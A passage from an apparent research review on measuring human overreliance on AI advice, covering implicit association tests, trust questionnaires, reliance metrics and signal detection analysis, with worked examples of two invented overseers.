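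Implicit measures sometimes agree with people's stated attitudes, but the agreement is weak and inconsistent. The table shows the studies with a known sample size. In those that compared machines with humans, a positive correlation means that people who said they liked the machines also tended to have IAT scores that favored them.

| Study | People | What the IAT compared | Stated attitude | Correlation |
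|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietta and colleagues | 829 | AI and humans | One question about AI | About 0.06, from grouped results |
| Diana and colleagues, Dutch | 158 | Robots and humans | Questionnaire about robots | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Diana and colleagues, Japanese | 162 | Robots and humans | Questionnaire about robots | −0.09 to −0.03 |
| Lee and Yen (2022), in *Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward Service Robots in the Hospitality Industry* | 108 | Robot and human service | Questionnaire about service robots | Positive and significant |
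| *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) | 113 | Two Army robots | Two questionnaires about robots | −0.09 and 0.05 |
| Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction* | 53 | Not specified | Self-report about robots | Weak and negative |

Lee and Yen report the clearest agreement between implicit and self-report measures. They adapted the IAT to compare robots with people as providers of hotel and restaurant services, and the scores correlated with both stated attitudes and intentions to use the robots. In a sample of 108, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so the link was not negligible. Intentions are still self-reported, though, and guests who say they would use a robot receptionist may choose a human one when they arrive.

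Two smaller or earlier studies found no agreement between implicit scores and self-reports. *Implicit Attitudes Toward Robots* (Sanders, Schafer and colleagues, 2016) also found that people implicitly favoured humans over robots, but the two measures did not correlate. Koch's negative correlation means very little, because in a sample of 53 people any correlation between −0.27 and 0.27 is compatible with no relationship.

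The difference between Diana and colleagues' Dutch and Japanese participants is harder to explain. Both groups took the same robot IAT and answered the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale, a questionnaire of 14 statements such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot". The correlation between IAT scores and answers to the section about interacting with robots was 0.31 in the Dutch sample and −0.07 in the Japanese one. With about 160 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

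The two groups may differ in how openly they answer questionnaires, or in what the statements mean to them. Diana and colleagues also excluded more Japanese participants than Dutch ones for incomplete data (210 versus 60). Whatever the reason, the agreement found in one country did not carry over to the other, so a company that validated a test on its Dutch staff could not assume that it would work on its Japanese staff.

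The avatar IAT did not correlate with the questionnaire in either country. This is less surprising, since the questionnaire is about robots and a computer-drawn face is not much like a robot.

### A hidden attitude or a poor test?

An implicit test that measured nothing would not correlate with a questionnaire. A missing correlation therefore doesn't show that the test reveals attitudes people don't know about or won't admit to, although researchers often interpret it that way.

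The Army robot study compared two remotely controlled reconnaissance robots, a tracked vehicle and Spot, a four-legged robot that resembles a dog. The participants, 113 undergraduates with an average age of about 19, filled in the same questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots and another about how comfortable they were with robots having power. They then took an IAT in which pictures of the two robots shared response keys with positive and negative words.

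The students responded faster when Spot shared a key with positive words (877 milliseconds on average) than when the tracked vehicle did (939). IAT scores did not correlate with either questionnaire. The abstract presents this as a sign that implicit tests are important for finding attitudes that self-reports miss.

A simpler explanation is that the measures were about different things. Suppose a student's liking for each robot has two parts: a general liking for robots (*G*) and a liking for that particular one (*s* for Spot and *t* for the tracked vehicle). The IAT compares the two robots:

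(*G* + *s*) − (*G* + *t*) = *s* − *t*

General liking, *G*, cancels out of the IAT score, while the questionnaires measure something close to *G*. The two would therefore have no reason to correlate even if every student were honest and both measures were flawless. The students were apparently never asked which of the two robots they preferred. If most had said Spot, there would be no need to suppose a hidden attitude.

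*Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* considers other explanations in its discussion. The students had no military experience, so their questionnaire answers may not have meant much, and they may have favoured Spot just because they like dogs. The test's internal consistency was very high (0.89), but a consistent test can still measure fondness for dogs rather than attitudes to robots. In oversight, an IAT that seems to measure trust in a diagnostic system could similarly be measuring how much people like the look of its interface.

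A mismatch between the measures doesn't explain everything. Fietta and colleagues' counts, with the missing cells worked out by subtraction, show how people with different stated opinions of AI scored on the IAT.

| Stated opinion of AI | Implicitly preferred humans | No clear preference | Implicitly preferred AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 439 (75%) | 107 (18%) | 38 (7%) | 584 |
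| Neutral | 158 (81%) | 26 (13%) | 10 (5%) | 194 |
| Negative | 42 (82%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) | 51 |

The rows are nearly the same. People who disliked AI were only slightly more likely than people who liked it to score as preferring humans. If the two measures were unrelated, about 108 participants would have fallen into matching categories by chance, and 106 did.

The IAT and the question should have been somewhat related, even though the IAT compared AI with humans and the question was only about AI. If people's attitudes to AI and to humans vary equally and are unrelated, perfect measures of "AI compared with humans" and "AI" would correlate at 0.71. Ordinary measurement noise might reduce that to about 0.5, and sorting people into three rough groups might reduce it to about 0.3. The correlation in the grouped results is about 0.06.

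So either people's implicit and stated attitudes to AI really differ, or the measurements were worse than usual. The second explanation is quite likely, given how the study was run. Participants earned 10 US cents for the study, and Fietta and colleagues excluded 139 of them for pressing keys too fast to be following the instructions. Others may have been careless in ways that were harder to detect. The stated opinion also came from a single question, which is usually a noisier measure than a full questionnaire.

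The 216 participants who worked in AI had more favourable IAT scores than the others, which suggests that the test did reflect attitudes to some extent. But working in AI explained only about 3% of the variation in scores (and 2% of the variation in stated opinions), and familiarity with the pictures of AI products could account for some of the difference.

Researchers would need more than a low correlation to show that an IAT about AI detects a separate attitude. They could use a questionnaire that asks for the same comparison as the test and has enough items to be reliable. They could also ask people to predict their own IAT scores, as Hahn and colleagues did for race and other social categories, though nobody seems to have tried this with AI. If people who rated AI favourably still predicted a preference for humans, the attitude would not be hidden from them.

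Above all, if an implicit attitude is separate from the explicit one, it should predict behaviour that the questionnaire doesn't. Diana and colleagues justify using the IAT partly by saying that implicit measures predict behaviour better than explicit ones, but the meta-analyses do not support this as a general rule. For machines, the X-ray study comes closest to showing a separate effect, since implicit attitude helped predict trust beyond what stated propensity predicted. A sceptic could fairly call this weak evidence, because it is a single study and its outcome was ratings rather than behaviour.

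More realistic materials might help. Most of these tests used still pictures of robots or products participants had never encountered, while an overseer has to judge a familiar system in action. *Real-world implicit association task for studying mind perception* describes a version of the IAT for things that are physically present. In a sample analysis, participants responded to actions by a human actor and by Pepper, a humanoid robot, while software recorded their response times and mouse movements. The task was designed to study how people attribute minds to robots, not how far they trust them. A similar test could show overseers real output from the system they supervise, which would at least make clear what the attitude was about.

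## Do stated trust and attitudes predict reliance any better?

On average, questionnaires about trust predict reliance only weakly. In the main review of the evidence, stated trust in an automated system correlated at about 0.15 with reliance on it. That is close to what the meta-analyses suggest for an implicit test, so an IAT could easily match a typical trust questionnaire. But questionnaires seem to predict reliance better when they ask about one particular system and about the person's confidence in doing the task without it, so those are the questionnaires an IAT has to improve on.

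### What the questionnaires ask

Some questionnaires measure how readily a person trusts machines in general, with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". Others ask about a single system. According to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used is the Trust in Automation Scale, in which people rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale covers hopes and worries about AI as a whole. Complacency questionnaires measure a general tendency to leave automation unchecked.

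Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* that two common trust questionnaires measure different things.

People's answers to one questionnaire can also predict their answers to another without predicting what they do. The doctoral thesis *Can I get a second opinion?* describes a medical screening task in which participants could use automation. They also completed questionnaires about complacency, propensity to trust, personality and attitudes to risk. Their answers predicted how much they said they trusted the automation, but not how much they used it.

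### The average across studies

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected studies that asked people about their trust and also recorded their behaviour, such as switching automation on, acting on its alarms and accepting its silence as a sign that all was well. The 25 correlations between trust and behaviour ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton reports a weighted average of 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. At that correlation, an employer who used trust scores to guess which of two people relied more on a system would be right about 55% of the time.

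Patton's dissertation gives the average correlation as 0.15 in its results chapter and 0.13 in its discussion. The abstract of the journal version, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), describes the average only as "quite low". Weighting the dissertation's correlations by sample size gives about 0.16, so the discrepancy hardly matters. However, the average depends heavily on one paper, by Chien and colleagues, which supplies five of the correlations and half the total weight. Without that paper, the average falls to 0.10.

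The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from an experiment with six people. With so few people, it is not statistically significant, and the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly perfect. The same researchers found a correlation of −0.16 in another sample of six.

Patton accepted trust ratings from any point in a study, including after people had used the system. Some people may have said they trusted the system because they had already relied on it without trouble, so the average may be higher than an employer would find by asking people before they use it.

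Trust and reliance often rise together when a system improves, which may explain why researchers have treated one as a measure of the other. Patton and Wickens found that higher accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as reliance. Suppose an upgrade raises average trust from 5 to 7 out of 10 and average use by 10 percentage points. The people who trust the system most may still not be the ones who use it most. The figure of 0.15 describes these differences between people, not changes in the average.

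### Seventeen army aviators

Professionals may differ from the students and online volunteers in most of this research. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications, all at once. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in two.

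Aviators who said they generally trusted automation also gave this system higher trust ratings after the trials. But neither general trust nor trust in the system predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts.

Task type and workload did predict how the aviators used the automation. They handed over resource management on 59 of 68 occasions, tracking on 51, communications on 25 and system monitoring on 24. They were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload as high. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% accurate made no significant difference.

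A sample of 17 can show only that a very strong relationship between trust and reliance is unlikely. At that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and a true correlation of 0.15 would be detected less than 10% of the time. Giving each aviator more trials doesn't help much with general trust, because each still has only one general trust score.

The study was much better suited to finding effects of task and workload than effects of trust, because every aviator did all four tasks in all four trials, giving 272 observations to compare. It is therefore good evidence that task and workload affect the use of automation, but very weak evidence that trust does not.

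### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a larger experiment that recorded how often people followed wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had all attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most of their first answers, they saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against a visual guide.

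When the AI was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues also report these changes as a share of all AI-advised rounds, including those with correct advice (3.9% and 9.0%). The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1% of all AI-advised rounds). These rejection rates may be too high because they seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

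To separate the possible causes, the team ran a logistic regression on 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. This method estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of following wrong advice when the others stay the same.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Being a cadet | −0.937 | 0.371 |
| Favourable beliefs about AI | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| AI background (knowledge, familiarity and experience) | 0.069 | 0.116 |

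Cadets had 61% lower odds of following wrong advice. People with more favourable beliefs had 7% higher odds (apparently per standard deviation), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% lower to 35% higher, so a small effect in either direction is possible. All the characteristics together, including age, sex and practice accuracy, explained very little of the variation in who followed the wrong advice.

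The cadets and the public differed in overreliance, although their average trust in AI was almost the same (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). The cadets were more likely to say that AI had many beneficial uses, but less likely to say it was more accurate than people. Combining such answers into one score may hide the belief that matters most for checking advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped the cadets, but they could not test this. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for practice accuracy, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

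### Attitudes to AI and judging its answers

Two other experiments from 2026 measured stated attitudes to AI as a whole. In the first, reported in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) had 103 people judge whether 30 answers to short problems were correct. The researchers had written all the answers, but labelled half as coming from ChatGPT and half from "Computer". Participants accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled ChatGPT and 63.4% of the others.

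Trust in AI did not predict who gave the ChatGPT label more weight. Its correlation with the difference in acceptance was 0.010. The correlations for positive and negative attitudes to AI were −0.006 and 0.019.

These near-zero correlations are weak evidence because the difference in acceptance was a very noisy measure, with an internal consistency of only 0.106. The attenuation formula implies that even if trust and the effect of the label were perfectly related, the observed correlation would be only about 0.30. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.09, too small to detect reliably with 103 people. Fabio and colleagues caution that their results do not show trust to be irrelevant.

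The measure would also miss the overreliance of anyone who accepted every answer from both sources.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at using its guidance. The 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for the rest. The guidance was right for half of the faces. In the AI group, participants' answers agreed with the guidance on an average of 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. People followed human guidance about as often.

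The team measured discrimination with a score called d′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 for someone who cannot tell the two kinds of face apart and about 3 for someone who rarely makes a mistake. Because of how they calculated it, d′ also measures how well people distinguished right guidance from wrong. The AI group averaged 0.87, and d′ was 0.19 lower for each extra point on a five-point attitude scale. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, a drop of that size from the average would reduce accuracy from about 67% to 63%. Attitudes to AI had no significant effect in the group with human guidance.

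The part of the questionnaire about worries predicted discrimination, but the part about enthusiasm for AI's benefits did not. Pearson and colleagues scored the worries part in reverse, so a high score meant few worries about AI. People with few worries may have checked the AI's guidance less carefully, but they answered the questionnaire after the task, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

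### Why the results differ

The same attitude can improve decisions when a system is accurate and worsen them when it is not. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, the guidance was no more accurate than a coin toss. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) used another face task, with a simulated facial recognition system that was right 95% of the time. The 160 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with the system's answers. Those who said they trusted the system improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with about 6 for those who did not.

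The studies also differed in what they counted as reliance and in when they asked people about their attitudes.

| Study | People | Advice correct | Questionnaire | Behaviour or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranes and colleagues | 17 | 70% or 90% | Before the task and after each trial | Use of automation |
| Kahn and colleagues | 938 | About half | After the task | Following wrong advice |
| Fabio and colleagues | 103 | Two-thirds | After the task | Extra acceptance of answers labelled ChatGPT |
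| Pearson and colleagues | 295 | Half | After the task | Telling real faces from synthetic ones |
| Carragher and colleagues | 160 | 95% | Before using the system | Improvement in accuracy |

The results of Kahn and colleagues and of Pearson and colleagues may not conflict, although only one was statistically significant. Both studies gave people advice that was often wrong, and in both, people with more favourable attitudes did slightly worse. Kahn and colleagues combined hopes and worries in a single score. If only worries matter, as in the face experiment, adding the hopes would have weakened any relationship.

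None of these studies gives employers a figure they can apply to real overseers. Most AI systems at work are right far more often than half the time. The two experiments with the most accurate systems measured how much people used the automation and how much their accuracy improved, not how many of the system's errors they missed. A hospital would need to know whether trust or worry predicts who misses the rare errors of a system that is nearly always right.

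### What else makes people rely on a system

Overseers' reliance depends on the system's accuracy, their confidence in themselves and their workload. Patton's review describes accuracy as one of the strongest influences. People use a system that is right 80% of the time more than one that is right 60% of the time, although they usually underestimate how accurate the system is. The aviators did not respond to the gap between 70% and 90%, which suggests that busy people may not notice small differences.

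Self-confidence can affect reliance even when it is misplaced. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their ability to match faces was almost unrelated to their skill. Two equally skilled overseers might therefore rely on the same system to very different degrees.

Heavy workload usually increases reliance. Patton suggests that an overloaded operator may have to depend on automation to keep up, whether or not they trust it. But the evidence is mixed, and some experiments have found less reliance under load.

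Difficulty works similarly, but people may respond more to how hard a task feels than to how hard it is. In one of Patton's experiments, students had to match package codes while dispatching trucks, and could choose whether to have an automatic alert for the trucks. Making the codes harder to match reduced accuracy on both tasks, but it did not reduce the students' self-confidence or significantly change how many used the alert. In a later experiment, Patton changed how hard the task seemed without changing how hard it was, and perceived workload did influence use of the automation.

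Time pressure can change reliance without changing trust. Patton cites a review by Hoff and Bashir that lists time pressure among several factors that can do this. For example, a radiologist with two minutes per scan may accept an AI suggestion they would have checked if they had ten minutes.

These influences reduce the share of the variation in reliance that a general attitude can explain. Suppose attitude to AI correlates at 0.3 with overreliance when all overseers have the same workload. If their workloads then differ enough to double the variance in overreliance, and workload is unrelated to attitude, the correlation falls to about 0.21. Laboratory studies often give everyone much the same task and system, so a correlation of 0.15 found there could be lower at work.

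A person's general attitude also stays much the same during the day, while their reliance changes. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command if they had already approved many others. A questionnaire completed at the start of the session could not have shown when each person's attention would lapse.

Finally, a general opinion of AI probably matters less as people get to know a system, just as implicit attitudes seemed to.

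### The case for questionnaires

Questions about a specific system come closer to what an overseer has to judge. McGrath and colleagues asked 270 people to read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans, or an app that diagnoses illness. The description said the system had performed either well or badly. Participants then rated their trust in the system and their intention to use it. The table shows how much of the variation in intention to use the system the researchers could explain as they added information.

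| Information used | Car | Assistant | Medical app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, education, and general trust in machines and people | 16% | 1% | 4% |
| The above and how well the system had performed | 35% | 42% | 64% |
| The above and trust in this system | 77% | 73% | 88% |

General trust barely predicted intentions for two of the three systems, while trust in the particular system predicted them strongly. But the last row exaggerates how well a questionnaire would predict behaviour. Participants only imagined using the systems, and they answered the questions about trust and intentions one after the other. Someone who has just agreed with "I can trust the system" is unlikely to disagree with "I would follow the system's recommendation". In studies that recorded behaviour, trust in a specific system often predicted it poorly, as with the aviators.

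Stated trust may predict reliance better when overseers are also asked about their self-confidence. In 1992, Lee and Moray proposed subtracting people's confidence in doing a task themselves from their trust in the automation. An overseer who rates the system 8 out of 10 and their own ability 9 would score −1, while one who rates the system 6 and their own ability 3 would score 3. The second overseer trusts the system less but has a better reason to rely on it.

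Carragher and colleagues tested this measure using ratings taken before participants used the facial recognition system. The difference score correlated at 0.32 with how much of the possible improvement people achieved, compared with 0.18 for trust alone and −0.17 for self-confidence alone. In the truck experiment, Patton found that the difference score distinguished between students who chose the alert never, once and both times, while trust alone only distinguished those who never chose it from the rest. However, the students rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

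Neither study shows that the difference score identifies people who overrely. Carragher and colleagues' system made only two mistakes in 40 decisions. A participant who copied every answer would have scored 95%, above the 91.3% average for people using the system, so high scorers may have improved partly because they accepted more of its answers, right or wrong. Researchers would need a system with more errors, or many more decisions, to find out whether high scorers also missed more of its mistakes.

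Asking people how they make decisions might also help predict reliance. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) reports that people with a more vigilant decision-making style spent longer looking through an AI's explanations. Time spent on explanations is closer to checking than a general opinion of AI is, but people who look longer may still miss the error.

In the 2013 X-ray study, the automation IAT helped predict trust beyond people's stated general propensity to trust machines. This is the best evidence that an IAT adds something to a questionnaire, but it now looks weaker because McGrath and colleagues' results suggest that general propensity is a weak baseline. A fairer test would compare the IAT with ratings of trust in the particular system and of self-confidence. Those two questions take a few seconds, and overseers could answer them again whenever the system changed.

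## How can overreliance be measured directly?

The most direct way to measure overreliance is to give people some wrong AI outputs and count how many they accept. This measures the behaviour an employer cares about, so nobody has to infer it from an attitude. But someone has to know which outputs are wrong, and each person has to see enough of them to separate carelessness from bad luck. Researchers also measure reliance in other ways, and two measures can rank the same people in opposite orders.

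### Five measures and two overseers

Two more invented overseers, A and B, review the same 100 cases. Each case has two possible answers, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", so rejecting a wrong output leaves only the right answer. The AI is right on 80 cases and wrong on 20. A accepts 76 of the right outputs and 16 of the wrong ones, while B accepts 60 of the right outputs and 4 of the wrong ones. A therefore ends with 80 correct answers (76 right outputs accepted + 4 wrong outputs rejected) and B with 76 (60 + 16).

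A is more accurate but missed 16 of the AI's errors, while B missed four. If accepting a wrong output does at least a third more harm than rejecting a right one, B does less harm overall. Medical examiners have had a similar problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes data from one medical school in which many students with high overall marks in practical exams missed actions essential to patient safety.

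Some measures of reliance also require the answer each person would have given without the AI. Suppose A and B are equally skilled and answer every case before seeing the AI's output. Each person's initial answers are right on 56 of the 80 cases the AI gets right and 16 of the 20 it gets wrong. Neither changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Measure | Formula | Needs a first answer? | A | B |
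|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Outputs accepted / all outputs | No | 92% | 64% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs | No | 80% | 20% |
| Switch fraction | Answers changed to match the AI / first answers that differed from the AI's | Yes | 80% | 10% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers corrected by following the AI / wrong first answers where the AI was right | Yes | 83% | 17% |
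| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept / right first answers where the AI was wrong | Yes | 25% | 100% |

The agreement rate exaggerates how much people rely on the AI. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, it includes cases where the person had already reached the same answer. A and B each had 60 such cases. The switch fraction excludes these cases but counts good and bad changes alike. Of A's 32 changes, 20 corrected a mistake and 12 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

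Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) separate helpful changes of answer from harmful ones. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the pair in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their case-by-case definitions. Someone who always follows the AI has a perfect RAIR and someone who always ignores it has a perfect RSR, so neither number means much alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised RAIR compared with feature-based ones but lowered RSR compared with no explanation, so reporting only RAIR would have made them look like a success.

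RSR also leads to a different conclusion about B. B would have got the four wrong outputs it accepted wrong anyway, so B never gave up a right answer because of the AI. B therefore did not overrely under the strict definition, which counts only accepted errors that the person could have caught. An employer may still want to count those four errors, because an overseer who shares the AI's mistakes can't correct them. But the remedy would be to teach B more about the task, and a test of attitudes to AI would not detect that need.

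Papers also use the same name for different formulas. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of cases where the first answer differed from the AI's. By that formula, A's overreliance is 30% (12 of 40), although A accepted 80% of the AI's wrong outputs. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if the formulas match.

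When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a radiologist first judges a tumour to be 20 mm wide, the AI estimates 30 mm and the radiologist settles on 28 mm, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.8, because the radiologist moved 8 of the 10 mm towards it. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI and a weight of 1 means adopting its estimate. The measure requires a first estimate and can't show whether following the AI was wise. It is also undefined when the first estimate matches the AI's.

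Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people to answer before they saw the AI's advice. The measures need this first answer, but giving it may change how people respond to the advice, since they may want to defend what they said. Many overseers never give a first answer at work. A programmer who approves an agent's commands has no first answer to compare, and a radiologist may see the software's marks as soon as the scan opens. A better measure for these jobs is how often people accept wrong advice, reported alongside how often they reject right advice.

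### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

Judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right can be unfair. If an AI is right 95% of the time and an overseer has no way to check a particular output, accepting it is sensible even if it proves wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows, for each case, whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right.

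Their method looks only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and it uses four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. For A and B it is 80, the AI's own score.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If they could always tell who was right, they would score 96, because A and B each shared four of the AI's mistakes.
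- The restricted benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but could choose the best cases for it.
- The last score is the person's own.

Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − person's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

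A followed the AI in 32 of the 40 disagreements, although the AI was right in only 24. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 32 times would choose those 24 and eight others, and would score 88. A's reliance loss is (96 − 88) / 16 = 0.5, and A's discrimination loss is (88 − 80) / 16 = 0.5, so half of A's shortfall comes from following the AI too often and half from following it on the wrong cases. B followed the AI four times and was right to do so each time. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it four times would also score 76, so B has no discrimination loss and a reliance loss of 1.25, which comes entirely from using the AI too little.

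The benchmark of 96 is probably too high, because some scans are ambiguous and no one could tell from them whether the AI or the radiologist was right. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark calculated this way as an upper limit and estimate a lower one by grouping similar cases. The example also counts every correct answer equally. With Guo and colleagues' method, a researcher can give missed errors more weight, which would make B look better and A worse.

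The distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original team suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the gap between their performance and the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

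If the same is true at work, persuading overseers to trust an AI less, or hiring people who already trust it less, would prevent few mistakes. These overseers would follow the AI less often, but they would still follow it when they shouldn't.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A test that asks people to answer before seeing the AI's prediction could therefore underestimate how often they would follow the AI at work.

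### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory makes a similar distinction without needing a first answer. Engineers and psychologists developed it for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight, where the "signal" is an inaccurate or unfair output.

Suppose each output causes the overseer some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs cause more on average, but some right outputs cause more than some wrong ones. Sensitivity, the *d*′ in Pearson and colleagues' face experiment, is the difference between the average suspicion caused by wrong outputs and by right ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how much suspicion the overseer needs before rejecting an output, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. An overseer with a high criterion rejects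 only outputs that seem very suspicious.

Researchers estimate both from two rates. The hit rate (*H*) is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate (*F*) is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.05 becomes −1.64.

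| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 20 (0.20) | 4 of 80 (0.05) | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| B | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 20 of 80 (0.25) | 1.52 | −0.08 |

B is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones and also needs much less suspicion to reject an output. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs:

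best *c* = ln[(right outputs / wrong outputs) × (cost of rejecting a right output / cost of accepting a wrong one)] / *d*′

When both mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion is 1.73 for A and 0.91 for B. B could raise the number of correct answers from 76 to about 85 by adopting it. A could gain less than one correct answer, because A's low sensitivity limits how much any criterion can help. If a missed error is four times as bad as a wrongly rejected output, the best criterion is 0 for both, and B's criterion is already close to that.

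Liking AI could plausibly raise a person's criterion, because they would need a stronger reason to reject its output. But it can't help them recognize errors, which takes knowledge of the task and enough time and attention to use it. If A came to like AI less and A's criterion fell to 0 while sensitivity stayed the same, A would catch about 13 of the 20 errors instead of 4, but would also reject about 28 correct outputs instead of 4. B would still catch more errors and reject fewer correct outputs.

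An attitude test might therefore partly predict missed errors, by predicting the criterion. A favorable attitude could also reduce sensitivity if people who like AI check its work less carefully, as may have happened in the face experiment.

An experiment on sonar images shows that the criterion can change while sensitivity stays the same. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people to find mines on the seabed with an automated aid. The aid was always 83% accurate, but it raised false alarms on either 12% or 24% of the images without mines. People who did not know the rate were slightly more willing to report a mine when false alarms were more common, with their criterion falling from 1.12 to 1.01. People who knew the rate kept almost the same criterion (1.12 and 1.09). They also trusted the aid more, but were no better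 at telling mines from other objects. Because the criterion here is for reporting mines, not for rejecting the aid's advice, the experiment supports the general point about criterion and sensitivity more than any prediction about overseers.

In experiments with AI advice, people usually have low sensitivity. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses, fake videos and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those rates imply a *d*′ of only about 0.4. They also show a strong tendency to reject the AI's advice, so underreliance was the more common failure. (Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of their criterion but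 leaves *d*′ the same.)

When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its outputs will increase the number of correct decisions, which can look like better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

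Sensitivity is hard to estimate from a small number of errors. When A and B each review 20 wrong outputs, the difference between their criteria is far too large to be due to chance. Their sensitivities differ by 0.71, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.8, so A could be as good as B at spotting errors. With a test of this length, researchers can tell who rejects outputs more readily but may not be able to tell who is better at spotting errors.

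The formulas also fail if someone catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. An overseer who rejects all five wrong outputs would then get a hit rate of 5.5 / 6, or 0.92, instead of 1.

### Planted errors

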